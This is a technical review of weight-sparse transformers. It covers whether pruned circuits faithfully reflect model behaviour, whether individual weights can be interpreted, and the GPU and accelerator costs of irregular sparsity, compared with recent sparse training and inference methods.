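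The best evidence that the resulting circuits are real is that one of them could be used to predict a model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues traced how the model closes a list with either one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. If this is right, a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and cause an error, and it did. A very long list should dilute the signal so that the model closes a nested list with only one bracket. This also happened, in the full model as well as in the pruned one. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

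Getting that far took a researcher about a day for each of three circuits, which the team had picked because they looked simple. The quotation-mark circuit was the easiest to isolate. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

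### Do pruned circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori worried about this because earlier work had found that similar pruning methods could make networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. Pruning might therefore create a new solution from the model's parts.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the training stories would teach this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed only about 10 nodes. The method therefore favours real behaviour to some extent, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the model never learned.

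Other tests compared the same parts before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the person's name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and worked only because the remaining channels responded to little besides names. Some nodes changed meaning altogether, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.

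Drori also examined sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's gender. This fails when both people have the same gender. The full model handled 81% of same-gender sentences correctly. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender sentences, so they were using a shortcut that the full model could not have been relying on.

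Part of the explanation may be a rescaling step near the end of the network. Pruning removes most of the activity, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains, so a faint signal can determine the answer. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. This is not a complete fix, because it made circuits from one model generalise better but those from another generalise worse.

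These results weaken the 16-fold figure, which depends on the pruning method, but they don't overturn it. Drori set removed activations to zero, which gave smaller circuits in these models, but later suspected that mean ablation, which replaces them with their average value, would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation throughout. They also checked that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the isolated circuit. They acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in values from other inputs and requires the behaviour to stay the same wherever the explanation implies it should.

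Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. One commenter on the post praised the evidence that nodes change roles, but had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Another had seen similar problems when pruning models with a different technique and proposed a tougher test, in which an adversary removes whichever combination of supposedly irrelevant nodes does the most harm. A circuit that depends on removed parts cancelling each other out should fail. Nobody has reported whether sparse models keep their 16-fold advantage under this test.

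### Can people understand single weights?

Researchers can also judge these models without pruning, by examining one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model propose up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function.

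Suppose the proposed rule for a weight is "inside a quoted string". To pass the test, restoring the weight only inside quoted strings had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it only outside them could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing. The strictest version of the test used ten further samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

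| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights in the feed-forward layers. An ICML abstract for what is evidently the same study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher rates of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These rates match the results on one new sample.

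Drori's pair of models is the most useful comparison because both were trained on the same stories. On the strict test, the sparse model's rate was about six times the dense model's. Some of that gap may be noise, since few weights in a dense model have a large enough effect on their own to measure reliably. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also compared weights with effects of similar size, and the sparse models still had higher rates. This is good evidence, independent of the disputed pruning method, that weight sparsity itself makes a model easier to understand.

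The absolute pass rates are low. Even in OpenAI's sparse model, current methods produced a reliable short rule that passed the strict test for only about 15% of the nonzero weights, and for roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

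## Why do accelerators run irregular sparsity slowly?

A GPU reaches full speed only when it multiplies large, solid blocks of numbers. If the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, almost every large block contains a few of them, so the GPU must either multiply blocks that are almost entirely zeros or use much slower parts of the chip. Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights wherever they fell, so their zeros form no pattern that a GPU can exploit.

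### How a GPU multiplies dense matrices

A layer multiplies a weight matrix by an activation matrix with one column per token. If the weight matrix has $M$ rows and $K$ columns and there are $N$ tokens, the result has $MN$ entries, each the sum of $K$ products, so the multiplication takes $2MNK$ FLOPs.

GPUs can multiply numbers faster than they can fetch them from main memory. NVIDIA's H100 has tensor cores, which are circuits built only to multiply small matrices. According to Hazy Research (2024), a Stanford group that writes fast GPU software, these cores can perform 989 trillion FLOPs per second (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, while the chip's main memory delivers about 3 terabytes per second. To keep the tensor cores busy, the chip therefore has to use each number it fetches from main memory in about 330 multiply-adds.

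Tiling lets a GPU use each number it loads many times. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that the GPU divides the output into rectangular tiles, typically up to 128 by 256 entries, and computes each one separately. It works along the $K$ dimension in stages, copying a block of weights and a block of activations into fast memory next to the tensor cores. For a 128 by 256 tile, the GPU loads 128 weights and 256 activations for each position along $K$ and multiplies every weight by every activation. That makes 32,768 multiply-adds from 384 numbers, or about 85 per number.

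These blocks mostly come from the L2 cache, an on-chip store that many tiles share, so data read once from main memory can serve several tiles. The cache supplies about 12 terabytes per second, so the tensor cores need to do roughly 82 multiply-adds per number loaded to run at full speed. A 128 by 256 tile just reaches that ratio. A 64 by 64 tile allows only 32, which would limit the chip to about 39% of its peak speed.

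The blocks also have to be regular. Hazy Research found that the H100 is so fast that computing memory addresses takes a substantial share of its resources. NVIDIA added a circuit, the Tensor Memory Accelerator, that copies a whole block from a single description.

### What scattered zeros break

If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the positions are random, a block of 128 by 64 weights contains about eight nonzero weights. Fewer than one block in a thousand is empty, so skipping empty blocks would save almost no computation. With blocks of 16 by 16, about 77% would be empty, but the GPU would still process the remaining 23% of the matrix even though only 0.1% of all the weights are nonzero. That limits the speed-up to about fourfold, and small blocks lose much of the benefit of data reuse.

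A program can instead store only the nonzero weights and their positions. *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (Gale, Zaharia and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard format called compressed sparse row, which lists each row's nonzero values alongside their column numbers. A 16-bit column number doubles the storage for a 16-bit weight. This matters little for a very sparse matrix, which still shrinks about 500-fold at a density of 0.1%. The greater problem is that the program has to read each column number before it can fetch the corresponding activations, so it can't copy them as part of a fixed block.

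Irregular sparsity also reduces data reuse, mainly for activations. Each nonzero weight still applies to every token, so the program can use it many times. But while each activation in a dense tile 128 rows high is multiplied by 128 weights, only about 1.3 of those weights are nonzero on average at a density of 1%, and usually none are at 0.1%. A program that fetches an activation for one weight can therefore rarely reuse it for nearby weights.

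Rows in an irregularly sparse matrix contain different numbers of nonzero weights. GPU threads run in groups of 32, and threads that finish short rows wait for those in the group with longer ones. Gale and colleagues reduced the waiting by reordering the rows so that each part of the chip received a similar amount of work. They also note that each row has a fixed startup overhead, which is spread over more useful arithmetic when the row has more nonzero weights. In a matrix with 2,048 columns and a density of 0.1%, the average row has about two nonzero weights, so the overhead is spread over little arithmetic.

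Tensor cores cannot process such scattered weights efficiently, so the program has to use the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores.

### When does skipping zeros pay?

Hazy Research puts the H100's capacity outside the tensor cores at about 60 TFLOP/s, roughly one-sixteenth of the tensor cores' 989. If both programs ran at these peak rates, the sparse one would be faster whenever

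$$\frac{2dMNK}{60} < \frac{2MNK}{989}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d < \frac{60}{989} \approx 6.1\%,$$

where $d$ is the density. Gao and colleagues quote the same two rates, but in their tests the CUDA cores were faster only below a density of 1%. If the crossover was close to 1%, the sparse program achieved only about one-sixth as large a fraction of its peak as the dense program did.

Poor data reuse could account for most of the slowdown. If the program fetches a new 16-bit activation for every multiply-add, it performs two FLOPs for every two bytes fetched, and the bandwidth of the memory that supplies the activations sets the maximum rate.

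| What limits the sparse program | Maximum rate | Density below which it is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in the CUDA cores | 60 TFLOP/s | 6.1% |
| Shared memory, the small stores beside the arithmetic units (33 terabytes per second) | 33 TFLOP/s | 3.3% |
| L2 cache (12 terabytes per second) | 12 TFLOP/s | 1.2% |

These are rough upper limits for the sparse program. They leave out the instructions that read column numbers and calculate addresses, which occupy the same general-purpose part of the chip. They also assume that the dense program reaches its peak, which real programs do not.

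Gale's results support a similar estimate. On the older V100 GPU, their sparse program overtook the dense one at a density of 29%. This is far higher than Gao's 1%, largely because Gale and colleagues compared the programs in 32-bit arithmetic, for which the V100 has no tensor cores. Both programs therefore used the same units, and the gap between 29% and 100% came from irregularity alone. Dividing 29% by the H100's ratio of 16 gives a crossover of about 1.8%. So most of the penalty comes from losing the tensor cores, and a further factor of three or more comes from moving scattered data.

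Better software can partly offset that second factor. *SparseRT* (2020) reports that NVIDIA's own sparse library could be ten times slower than dense multiplication on the matrix shapes common in deep learning, because it made little use of tiling. But no software can make CUDA cores match the throughput of tensor cores.

### Why is training harder than running a finished model?

Running a model requires only the forward product of weights and activations. Sparsity helps most when the model generates text for one user, because it then processes one token at a time. According to NVIDIA's guide, memory always limits the speed of multiplying a matrix by a single vector, so the tensor cores are mostly idle. A model with 1.9 billion weights has to read 3.8 gigabytes per token at 16 bits per weight. If only 1.9 million weights are nonzero, their values and column numbers take about 8 megabytes,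 which would fit in the H100's L2 cache. Serving many users together restores the data reuse that favours dense matrices.

Training needs three products of equal size for each weight matrix $W$. If $X$ holds the activations entering the layer and $G$ holds the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, they are

$$Y = WX, \qquad \nabla_X = W^{\top}G, \qquad \nabla_W = GX^{\top}.$$

Of the three matrix products in a training step, only the forward product and the input gradient use the sparse matrix $W$. The weight gradient $\nabla_W$ multiplies activations by gradients. If the two sparse products take a fraction $f$ of their dense time, the whole step speeds up by a factor of $3/(1+2f)$. Making them ten times faster therefore gives a speed-up of 2.5, and the limit as $f$ approaches zero is 3.

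Gao and colleagues rank all the updated weights at every step, so they need a gradient for every weight, even though almost all of the weights will be zero again after the step. Gale and colleagues describe an operation that computes the gradient only where the weights are already nonzero. This would remove the limit, but a missing connection would never receive a gradient, so training could not add it even if it would be useful. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the ranking or spreading it over many steps, but they haven't shown that this works at the densities they use. If training needed the full gradient only every hundredth step, the limit would rise from 3 to 300.

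The optimiser, AdamW, also stores data for every weight, including those set to zero. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. At four bytes per average, these take up about 15 gigabytes for 1.9 billion weights, compared with 15 megabytes for the 1.9 million nonzero weights alone. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but removing enough to save much memory noticeably harmed training. They mention optimisers that store less as a possible alternative.

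Choosing which weights to keep also takes time. PyTorch, the software library Gao and colleagues used, finds the largest entries by sorting, which is slow. They instead guessed a cut-off, counted the entries above it and adjusted the guess until the count was right. This method needs very few writes to memory and was much faster. Approximate selection could be faster still, but one version they tried divided the entries into groups that lined up with the rows of the matrix, which imposed an unintended pattern on the weights and made training worse.

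The gradual transition from dense to sparse during training may be the most serious obstacle. Sparse multiplication is faster than dense multiplication only below a density of about 1%. Gao's usual schedule doesn't reach that density until almost halfway through training, and the longer schedule for the largest and sparsest models doesn't reach it until about 79% of the way through. Even if the forward and input-gradient products took no time from then on, the complete run would be about 1.5 times as fast under the usual schedule and only 1.16 times as fast under the longer one.

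Gao and colleagues didn't use their sparse programs for training because that would have meant redesigning much of their code, which they wanted to keep easy to change. They think these software problems can be solved, but that it's unlikely anyone can drastically scale up such models without more research on them.

### What does 2:4 sparsity offer?

A compromise is to restrict where the zeros fall. In 2:4 sparsity, every group of four consecutive weights contains at least two zeros. The GPU stores the two remaining values and a two-bit position for each, so a group of 16-bit weights shrinks from 64 bits to 36. Every group needs two multiplications, which keeps the work evenly balanced, and the tensor core uses the stored positions to select the matching two of the four activations.

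In theory, this format doubles the dense speed. Lockwood notes in *peak FLOPS* that NVIDIA doubles a chip's advertised FLOPs for it, although the chip skips half the arithmetic rather than doing extra. In practice, the Meta study *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1.4 to 1.5 times the dense speed, and Gao's team also got less than a twofold speed-up.

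Very sparse weights fit this format with almost no adjustment. In a 2,048-by-8,192 matrix with randomly placed weights at a density of 1%, only about 17 of the 4.2 million groups would have more than two nonzero entries. At 0.1%, there would usually be none. But the format reserves two places in every group, so at a density of 0.1% about 499 of every 500 multiplications would still be by zero.

For matrices that are about half zeros, a further difficulty is that the weights can fit the 2:4 pattern in the forward pass but not in the backward pass. The pattern's groups of four must run along the dimension over which the GPU adds up products. That dimension runs across the rows of $W$ in the forward product, but down the columns for the input gradient, which uses the transposed matrix. If every row of a four-by-four block has its two nonzero weights in the first two columns, the rows follow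 the pattern, but those two columns contain four nonzero weights each, where the pattern allows only two.

One solution is to remove more weights for the backward pass. *Compression Trinity*, a doctoral thesis by Mozaffari (2026), calls this a double-pruned backward pass. If the first pruning leaves half the weights, in random positions, the second removes nearly a fifth of those left. The gradient is then computed with a slightly different matrix from the one used for the prediction.

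Madhyastha and colleagues measured what this does to a billion-parameter model. Sparsifying the first feed-forward matrix for the forward product alone raised the training loss from 2.758 to 2.784. Sparsifying its transpose as well raised it to 2.798. The results for the second feed-forward matrix were almost identical, so chance is a less likely explanation. Sparsifying both matrices in the forward product gave a loss of 2.844, so the loss rises further as more of the network becomes sparse.

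Training also has to keep repacking the weights, in both directions, because they change at every step. Gao and colleagues found it hard to combine the repacking efficiently with the multiplication, but Madhyastha and colleagues found the extra time negligible, partly because one repacking can serve several batches of text.

Pruned weights do nothing for the weight gradient, which doesn't involve $W$. Madhyastha's team accelerated that product by making the activations sparse instead.

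### Could a different chip close the gap?

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could make weight-sparse models as efficient as dense ones. Dense accelerators often use a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add units in which each unit passes numbers to its neighbours. This keeps the wires short and lets many units reuse each number that enters the grid. With scattered weights, any weight may need to reach any arithmetic unit. The extra wiring takes up area that could hold more arithmetic units, so a sparse chip would do less arithmetic per square millimetre.

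The argument is plausible, but Gao and colleagues present no chip design or measurements to support it. The number of possible connections does grow quickly. Directly connecting 1,024 sources to 1,024 destinations requires about a million crossing points, whereas a grid of 1,024 units needs only about 2,000 links between neighbours. Engineers can reduce the number of crossing points by sending data through several stages of switches, but this adds delay and control circuits.

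Hardware measurements partly support the concern about wiring. *ReDas* (2023), which proposes a reconfigurable systolic array, compared layouts of two existing kinds of 32-by-32 array and found that the more flexible kind needed about 9.5 times as much wire as the plain one. Supplying it with data also increased the area of its memory buffer from 2.3 to 14.1 square millimetres. However, that array's flexibility was for handling different matrix shapes. The comparison shows that flexible connections can require much more wire and buffer area, but it doesn't measure what irregular sparsity requires.

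*HighLight* (Wu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, comes closer to supporting Gao's argument. It calls the extra time, energy and area needed to exploit zeros a "sparsity tax", and describes this tax as high in designs for irregular zeros. In one such accelerator, SparTen, the logic that locates matching nonzero values takes up 55% of each processing element. Other designs avoid searching for matches but need large buffers to collect results that arrive in an irregular order.

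Wu, Tsai and colleagues' comparison also shows that the extra hardware can be worthwhile. They modelled a chip for irregular sparsity and one for 2:4 sparsity, with similar hardware resources, and multiplied each chip's energy use by its running time. On this measure, the irregular design did better on ResNet50, an image model in which many weights and about 60% of activations were zero, but worse on a transformer with few zero activations. This is weak evidence about a density of 0.1%, because the networks were much denser than Gao's and the researchers were promoting a third design of their own.

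Other designs suggest that the added area can be modest. *SparseZipper* (2025) estimates that support for multiplying two sparse matrices adds about 13% to the area of a 16-by-16 systolic array. In the sparse accelerator *Flexagon* (2023), memory occupies 74% of the chip. Three separate networks for combining results would add only 2% to the chip's area, but the switches and connections to attach them would add about 25%, and more on a larger chip. *VUSA* (2025) even claims to save area by using fewer physical multipliers when many weights are zero, but it says the earlier designs for irregular sparsity it reviews all add area. None of these figures shows how busy the multipliers would be on a matrix that is 99.9% zeros.

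The strongest challenge comes from Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras treats sparse multiplication as a series of simple operations, one for each nonzero weight. Each operation multiplies a row of activations, one for each token, by that weight and adds the result to a row of outputs. The chip finds the right rows only once per weight, however many tokens it processes, so not every multiplication needs its own irregular connection.

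The row-by-row operation needs far more memory bandwidth than a large dense multiplication. Cerebras (2022), in its Hot Chips conference slides, puts the memory traffic at 3 bytes per FLOP, compared with about 0.005 for the dense case. The company therefore places small memories beside every core. It claims 400 terabytes per second in an area the size of NVIDIA's A100 GPU, compared with 2 terabytes per second for the GPU. That comparison favors Cerebras because it sets on-chip memory against the GPU's separate main memory and leaves out the GPU's caches.

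A rough calculation suggests that the sparse chip would need a little over twice the area of an A100 running dense matrices to do useful multiplications at the same rate. Cerebras' wafer has about the area of 50 A100s. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, gives its peak as 7,500 TFLOP/s, or about 150 TFLOP/s per A100-sized area. *Scaling Up and Out*, from Cerebras, puts the wafer's memory bandwidth at 20,000 terabytes per second, which at 3 bytes per FLOP could sustain about 130 TFLOP/s per A100-sized area. The A100's tensor cores have a rated peak of 312 TFLOP/s on dense matrices.

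These are peak figures, mostly from the manufacturer, and they leave out the time spent reading positions and starting each operation. Cerebras says its system can train networks with 90% of their weights set to zero in an irregular pattern, but those networks are still a hundred times as dense as Gao's sparsest models. The calculation still supports Gao's claim that sparse chips will do less arithmetic per unit of area. It also suggests that the disadvantage could be closer to twofold than to the sixteenfold gap between an H100's tensor cores and its other units. Such a chip would help most with running finished models, because the dense weight gradient would still limit the gain in training.

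## How much of the hardware penalty has been recovered?

GPU software published in 2026 makes some sparse language models run faster than dense ones, but whole models run less than twice as fast. These gains all come from models far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest, in which about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Developers would also need a speed-up in both training and use, and on the large batches of text that training and busy services process.

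### Weights that are half zeros

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address irregular weights most directly, in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*. They work with models that were trained densely and then pruned by setting the least important 50% to 70% of the weights to zero. They report that no earlier GPU program for irregular sparsity was faster than dense multiplication in this range.

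Their program converts irregularly sparse weights to the 2:4 format, which tensor cores can process and which allows at most two nonzero weights in each group of four. If half the weights are zero at random, about 31% of the groups contain more than two nonzero weights and another 31% contain fewer than two. The program stores each surplus weight in an empty place nearby and records the move as two distances of four bits each. About 17.7% of the nonzero weights are moved. Fewer than 1% have no suitable place and go into a separate list. During the multiplication, the CUDA cores transfer the moved weights to a second 2:4 matrix, and the tensor cores process both matrices.

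This method saves memory traffic but little arithmetic. Four weights take about 39 bits instead of 64, which limits the speed-up over dense multiplication to about 1.6 times. The method therefore suits decoding, when a model generates text token by token and spends most of its time reading weights from memory.

On an H100 with half the weights at zero and batches of 16 or 32, Lu and colleagues' program ran on average 3.92 times as fast as Sputnik, the CUDA-core software from Gale's 2020 study. Sputnik is a weak baseline at this density because it doesn't use the tensor cores. The program was at most 1.64 times as fast as SpInfer, a recent alternative that does use them. Lu and colleagues also claim to be the first to beat dense multiplication on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, but they don't report an average speedup over it. When a model processes many tokens at once, as it does with a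 long prompt, their program is slower than NVIDIA's dense library.

Pruning itself damages the model. Lu's team reports perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss in nats. With the better of two pruning methods, setting half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to zero raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 6.88, a loss increase of 0.23 nats. Perplexity was 10.4 at 60% zeros and 68.8 at 70%, where the model is close to useless. Both methods prune a model after training, so the loss might rise much less in a model trained with sparse weights.

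Almost none of this gain would carry over to a density of 0.1%. Like plain 2:4 sparsity, the format reserves two places in every group of four, and nearly all of them would hold zeros. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no advantage over an older program, FlashLLM, at high sparsity. Using the format in training would be even harder, because converting a 30-billion-parameter model took 41 seconds on a CPU. That is acceptable for a finished model but impractical when the weights change at every step.

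### How TwELL exploits inactive neurons

The best results for both training and inference come from sparse activations. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Sakana AI and NVIDIA, kept the weights dense but made most neurons inactive on each token. It used ReLU and added a small penalty on the size of the activations to the training loss. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each feed-forward layer has 5,632 neurons. The recommended penalty reduced the average number active on a token from 911 to fewer than 30, or about 0.5% of the layer.

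Their models use a gated feed-forward layer, which has three weight matrices. For a token with vector $x$, the gate matrix decides which neurons are active. Each active neuron $n$ then computes a second value from $x$, multiplies it by its gate value and adds a vector to the output:

$$y = \sum_{n\ \text{active}} g_n\,(x \cdot u_n)\,d_n, \qquad g_n = \text{ReLU}(x \cdot w_n).$$

Here $w_n$, $u_n$ and $d_n$ are neuron $n$'s weights in the three matrices. The GPU has to compute every gate value, so one of the three products stays dense. It can then skip $u_n$ and $d_n$ for every neuron whose gate value isn't positive.

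The difficulty is passing on the list of active neurons with little overhead. An older format called ELLPACK packs all of a token's nonzero values at the start of its row, with their column numbers alongside. But a GPU computes each row in separate tiles, and no tile has access to the number of nonzero values in the others. To pack the whole row, the GPU would have to synchronize the tiles or run a second program that reads everything back from memory.

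TwELL, short for Tile-wise ELLPACK, packs each tile separately. Suppose the tiles are 256 neurons wide, which divides the 5,632 neurons into 22 tiles. The procedure is then:

1. The tensor cores multiply the tokens by one tile of the gate matrix, as in any dense multiplication, and ReLU sets the negative results to zero.
2. Before the results leave the chip's fast memory, the same program moves each token's positive values to the front of its tile. It also records their neuron numbers and how many there are.
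3. The program writes only this packed version to main memory. With a compression factor of 8, each tile has room for 32 values per token, against an average of little more than one.
4. A second program takes one token at a time and reads the 22 counts. For each active neuron, it loads $u_n$ and $d_n$, computes that neuron's contribution and adds it to the output.

Training needs a further step because some tokens activate hundreds of neurons. Making every row of a compact table long enough for those tokens would lose most of the memory savings. The training software therefore stores only the tokens with few active neurons in the table and puts the rest in an ordinary dense matrix, which the tensor cores process.

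This kind of sparsity also avoids the dense weight gradient. A neuron that is inactive on a token contributes nothing to the weight gradients for that token, so the GPU can skip it in the backward pass too. A gated layer needs nine large matrix products in a training step, and only the forward gate product remains dense.

Cetin and colleagues measured speed on eight H100s, with sequences of 2,048 tokens and training batches of a million tokens. They compared their models with others of the same size that had no activation penalty and used ordinary dense software.

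| Parameters | Inference speed | Training speed | Average accuracy, dense | Average accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −1.5% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | +7.1% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | +11.6% | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | +21.9% | 49.1% | 48.8% |

These are end-to-end measurements on large batches, so they are more convincing than tests of single multiplications. The gains are small given that more than 99% of the neurons are inactive. If the feed-forward layers did 80% of the arithmetic and two of their three multiplications took no time, inference would be 2.1 times as fast. Part of the largest model's training gain comes from fitting more text on each GPU at once.

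The accuracy scores barely changed, but loss is a more sensitive measure at these sizes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Cetin's team calls the increase in loss negligible, within 2% of the baseline for penalties up to slightly above the recommended one. Under a power law with Guide Labs' exponent, making up for a 2% higher loss would take 1.39 times the compute. An increase of 0.7% would cancel that model's gain in training speed, so it's not clear that the method saves any compute at equal loss.

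TwELL would also do little for the OpenAI models, because Gao and colleagues keep a quarter of the activations, about fifty times the share that Cetin's models keep. They found that some activation sparsity helps on top of weight sparsity, but that too much worsens the trade-off between capability and interpretability. The principle of packing results before they leave the chip might still transfer, since choosing the largest activations takes a significant part of the OpenAI models' training time.

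### Sparse steps, then dense steps

Regular patterns can also speed up training, but the savings depend on how much of the training is sparse. Madhyastha and colleagues combined 2:4 weights with Venom, a sparser pattern, for activations, so that every matrix multiplication in the feed-forward layers had one sparse input. Venom divides a matrix into blocks, keeps four columns of each block and applies the 2:4 pattern to those four. This leaves 12.5% of the entries when blocks are 16 columns wide and about 3% when they are 64 columns wide.

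Activations don't naturally fall into such blocks, so the method groups similar neurons, uses a router to send each token to a group, and reorders the tokens so that those using the same neurons are next to each other. Individual Venom matrix products ran about six times as fast as dense ones on an H200. Using Venom throughout training raised the loss of a billion-parameter model from 2.758 to 2.789.

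The billion-parameter model recovered the lost quality when the second half of its training used dense steps. After 30,000 sparse steps and 30,000 dense ones, its loss was 2.755, slightly better than the dense baseline's, and its average score on six benchmarks matched the baseline's 52.7%. With 40,000 sparse steps out of 60,000, the average fell to 51.8%.

The paper puts the speed-up for this model at 1.35 times. That figure is calculated from tests of single multiplications, not a timed run, but it is consistent with the paper's estimate that a sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.39 times, is too high for the recipe the paper describes. Only 10,000 of that model's 48,000 steps were sparse, so the run could be at most 1.26 times as fast even if those steps took no time. If each sparse step were 2.2 times as fast, the run would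 be about 1.13 times as fast.

Mozaffari reports a similar gain of up to 1.25 times for SLoPE, a method that keeps its regular weight pattern to the end of training. To recover accuracy, SLoPE adds low-rank adapters in the last 1% of training. Each adapter is a pair of narrow dense matrices that runs alongside a sparse one.

Both recipes repair the model in ways that would defeat the purpose of an interpretable one. Madhyastha's final steps fill the zeros back in, so the finished network is dense. SLoPE's adapters give every input a narrow route to every output, and a researcher tracing a circuit by hand would have to account for all of those routes.

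### Can training avoid the dense weight gradient?

The weight gradient is the main obstacle to faster training of weight-sparse models, because Gao and colleagues use it to choose which missing connections to add. Dynamic sparse training offers other ways to choose them. It keeps the model sparse from the first step and, at regular intervals, removes some connections and adds the same number elsewhere.

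*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) traces this approach to SET, a 2018 method that adds connections at random. RigL, from 2020, adds the missing connections with the largest gradients. It therefore needs gradients for weights that are zero, and *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) points out that this makes the backward pass dense. Top-KAST, also from 2020, explores a limited set of candidate weights, so it needs gradients for the candidates but not for the whole matrix.

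A recent successor, SMET, suggests that the full gradient may not be necessary. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that SET and RigL both cause the loss to jump whenever the connections change. They trace the jumps to the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. For a new connection, both averages start at zero. After the first gradient $g$, with the usual settings, the update is

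$$\alpha\,\frac{0.1\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.16\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. An established weight usually moves by less than $\alpha$. SMET corrects for the missing history, raises the learning rate of each new connection gradually over ten steps, and uses a higher learning rate overall when the model is sparser.

The table gives perplexities for a 350-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens of web text.

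| Method | How it adds connections | 50% density | 10% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | It adds none | 22.90 | 27.44 |
| RigL | Largest gradients | 25.75 | 29.90 |
| SET | At random | 24.71 | 28.96 |
| SMET, gradient version | Largest gradients | 22.52 | 26.50 |
| SMET | At random | 21.61 | 25.85 |

Random choice beat the gradient rule in every pairing, so the extra compute for the gradient brought no benefit here. That is encouraging for dropping the dense weight gradient, at least at densities of 10% and above. Without SMET's corrections, changing the connections gave worse results than keeping them fixed.

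At 0.1% density, random search would probably be too slow. SMET replaces a fifth of the active weights every 100 steps. At 10% density, the number of replacements matches the number of missing connections after about 4,500 steps. At 0.1%, that would take about 500,000 steps, five times as long as the longest run in the study. Lowering density from 50% to 10% also hurt quality, raising the loss by 0.18 nats, equivalent to about 2.6 times the compute by the same power-law conversion. OpenAI's sparsest models are a hundred times sparser than the 10% model.

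SMET also saves memory rather than time, by storing gradients and optimiser averages only for active weights. Xiao and colleagues report no faster training and say that a speedup still depends on better hardware and software. It is also unclear whether their fix would help Gao and colleagues, who found that discarding optimiser averages harmed training. Gao's team uses a different Adam setting, for which the formula above gives a first update of at most $0.45\,\alpha$, so oversized updates are unlikely to have caused the harm.

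Xiao's team measured faster inference when SMET kept or removed weights in whole blocks. With blocks of 64, a billion-parameter model ran about 1.3 times as fast as its dense equivalent at 30% density and 1.6 times as fast at 5%. In a separate test at 10% density, blocks of 32 raised perplexity by about one point compared with keeping or removing weights individually. Weight-sparse circuits are small partly because a neuron can keep only the few connections it needs. Blocks limit this because neighbouring connections must be kept or dropped together.

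### What would help at a density of 0.1%?

The table compares these results with the requirements of an interpretable weight-sparse model.

| Work | What is sparse | Share nonzero | Used for | Speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Weights, irregular | 30% to 50% | Generating text in small batches | Claimed to be faster, for single products |
| Cetin and colleagues | Activations | About 0.5% | Inference and training, large batches | 1.17 to 1.21 in inference, 0.99 to 1.22 in training |
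| Madhyastha and colleagues | Weights and activations, regular | 50% of weights | Training | 1.35 for 1 billion parameters, calculated |
| Mozaffari | Weights, regular | 50% | Training | Up to 1.25 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Weights, in blocks | 5% to 30% | Inference | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Required | Weights, irregular | About 0.1% | Inference and training, large batches | |

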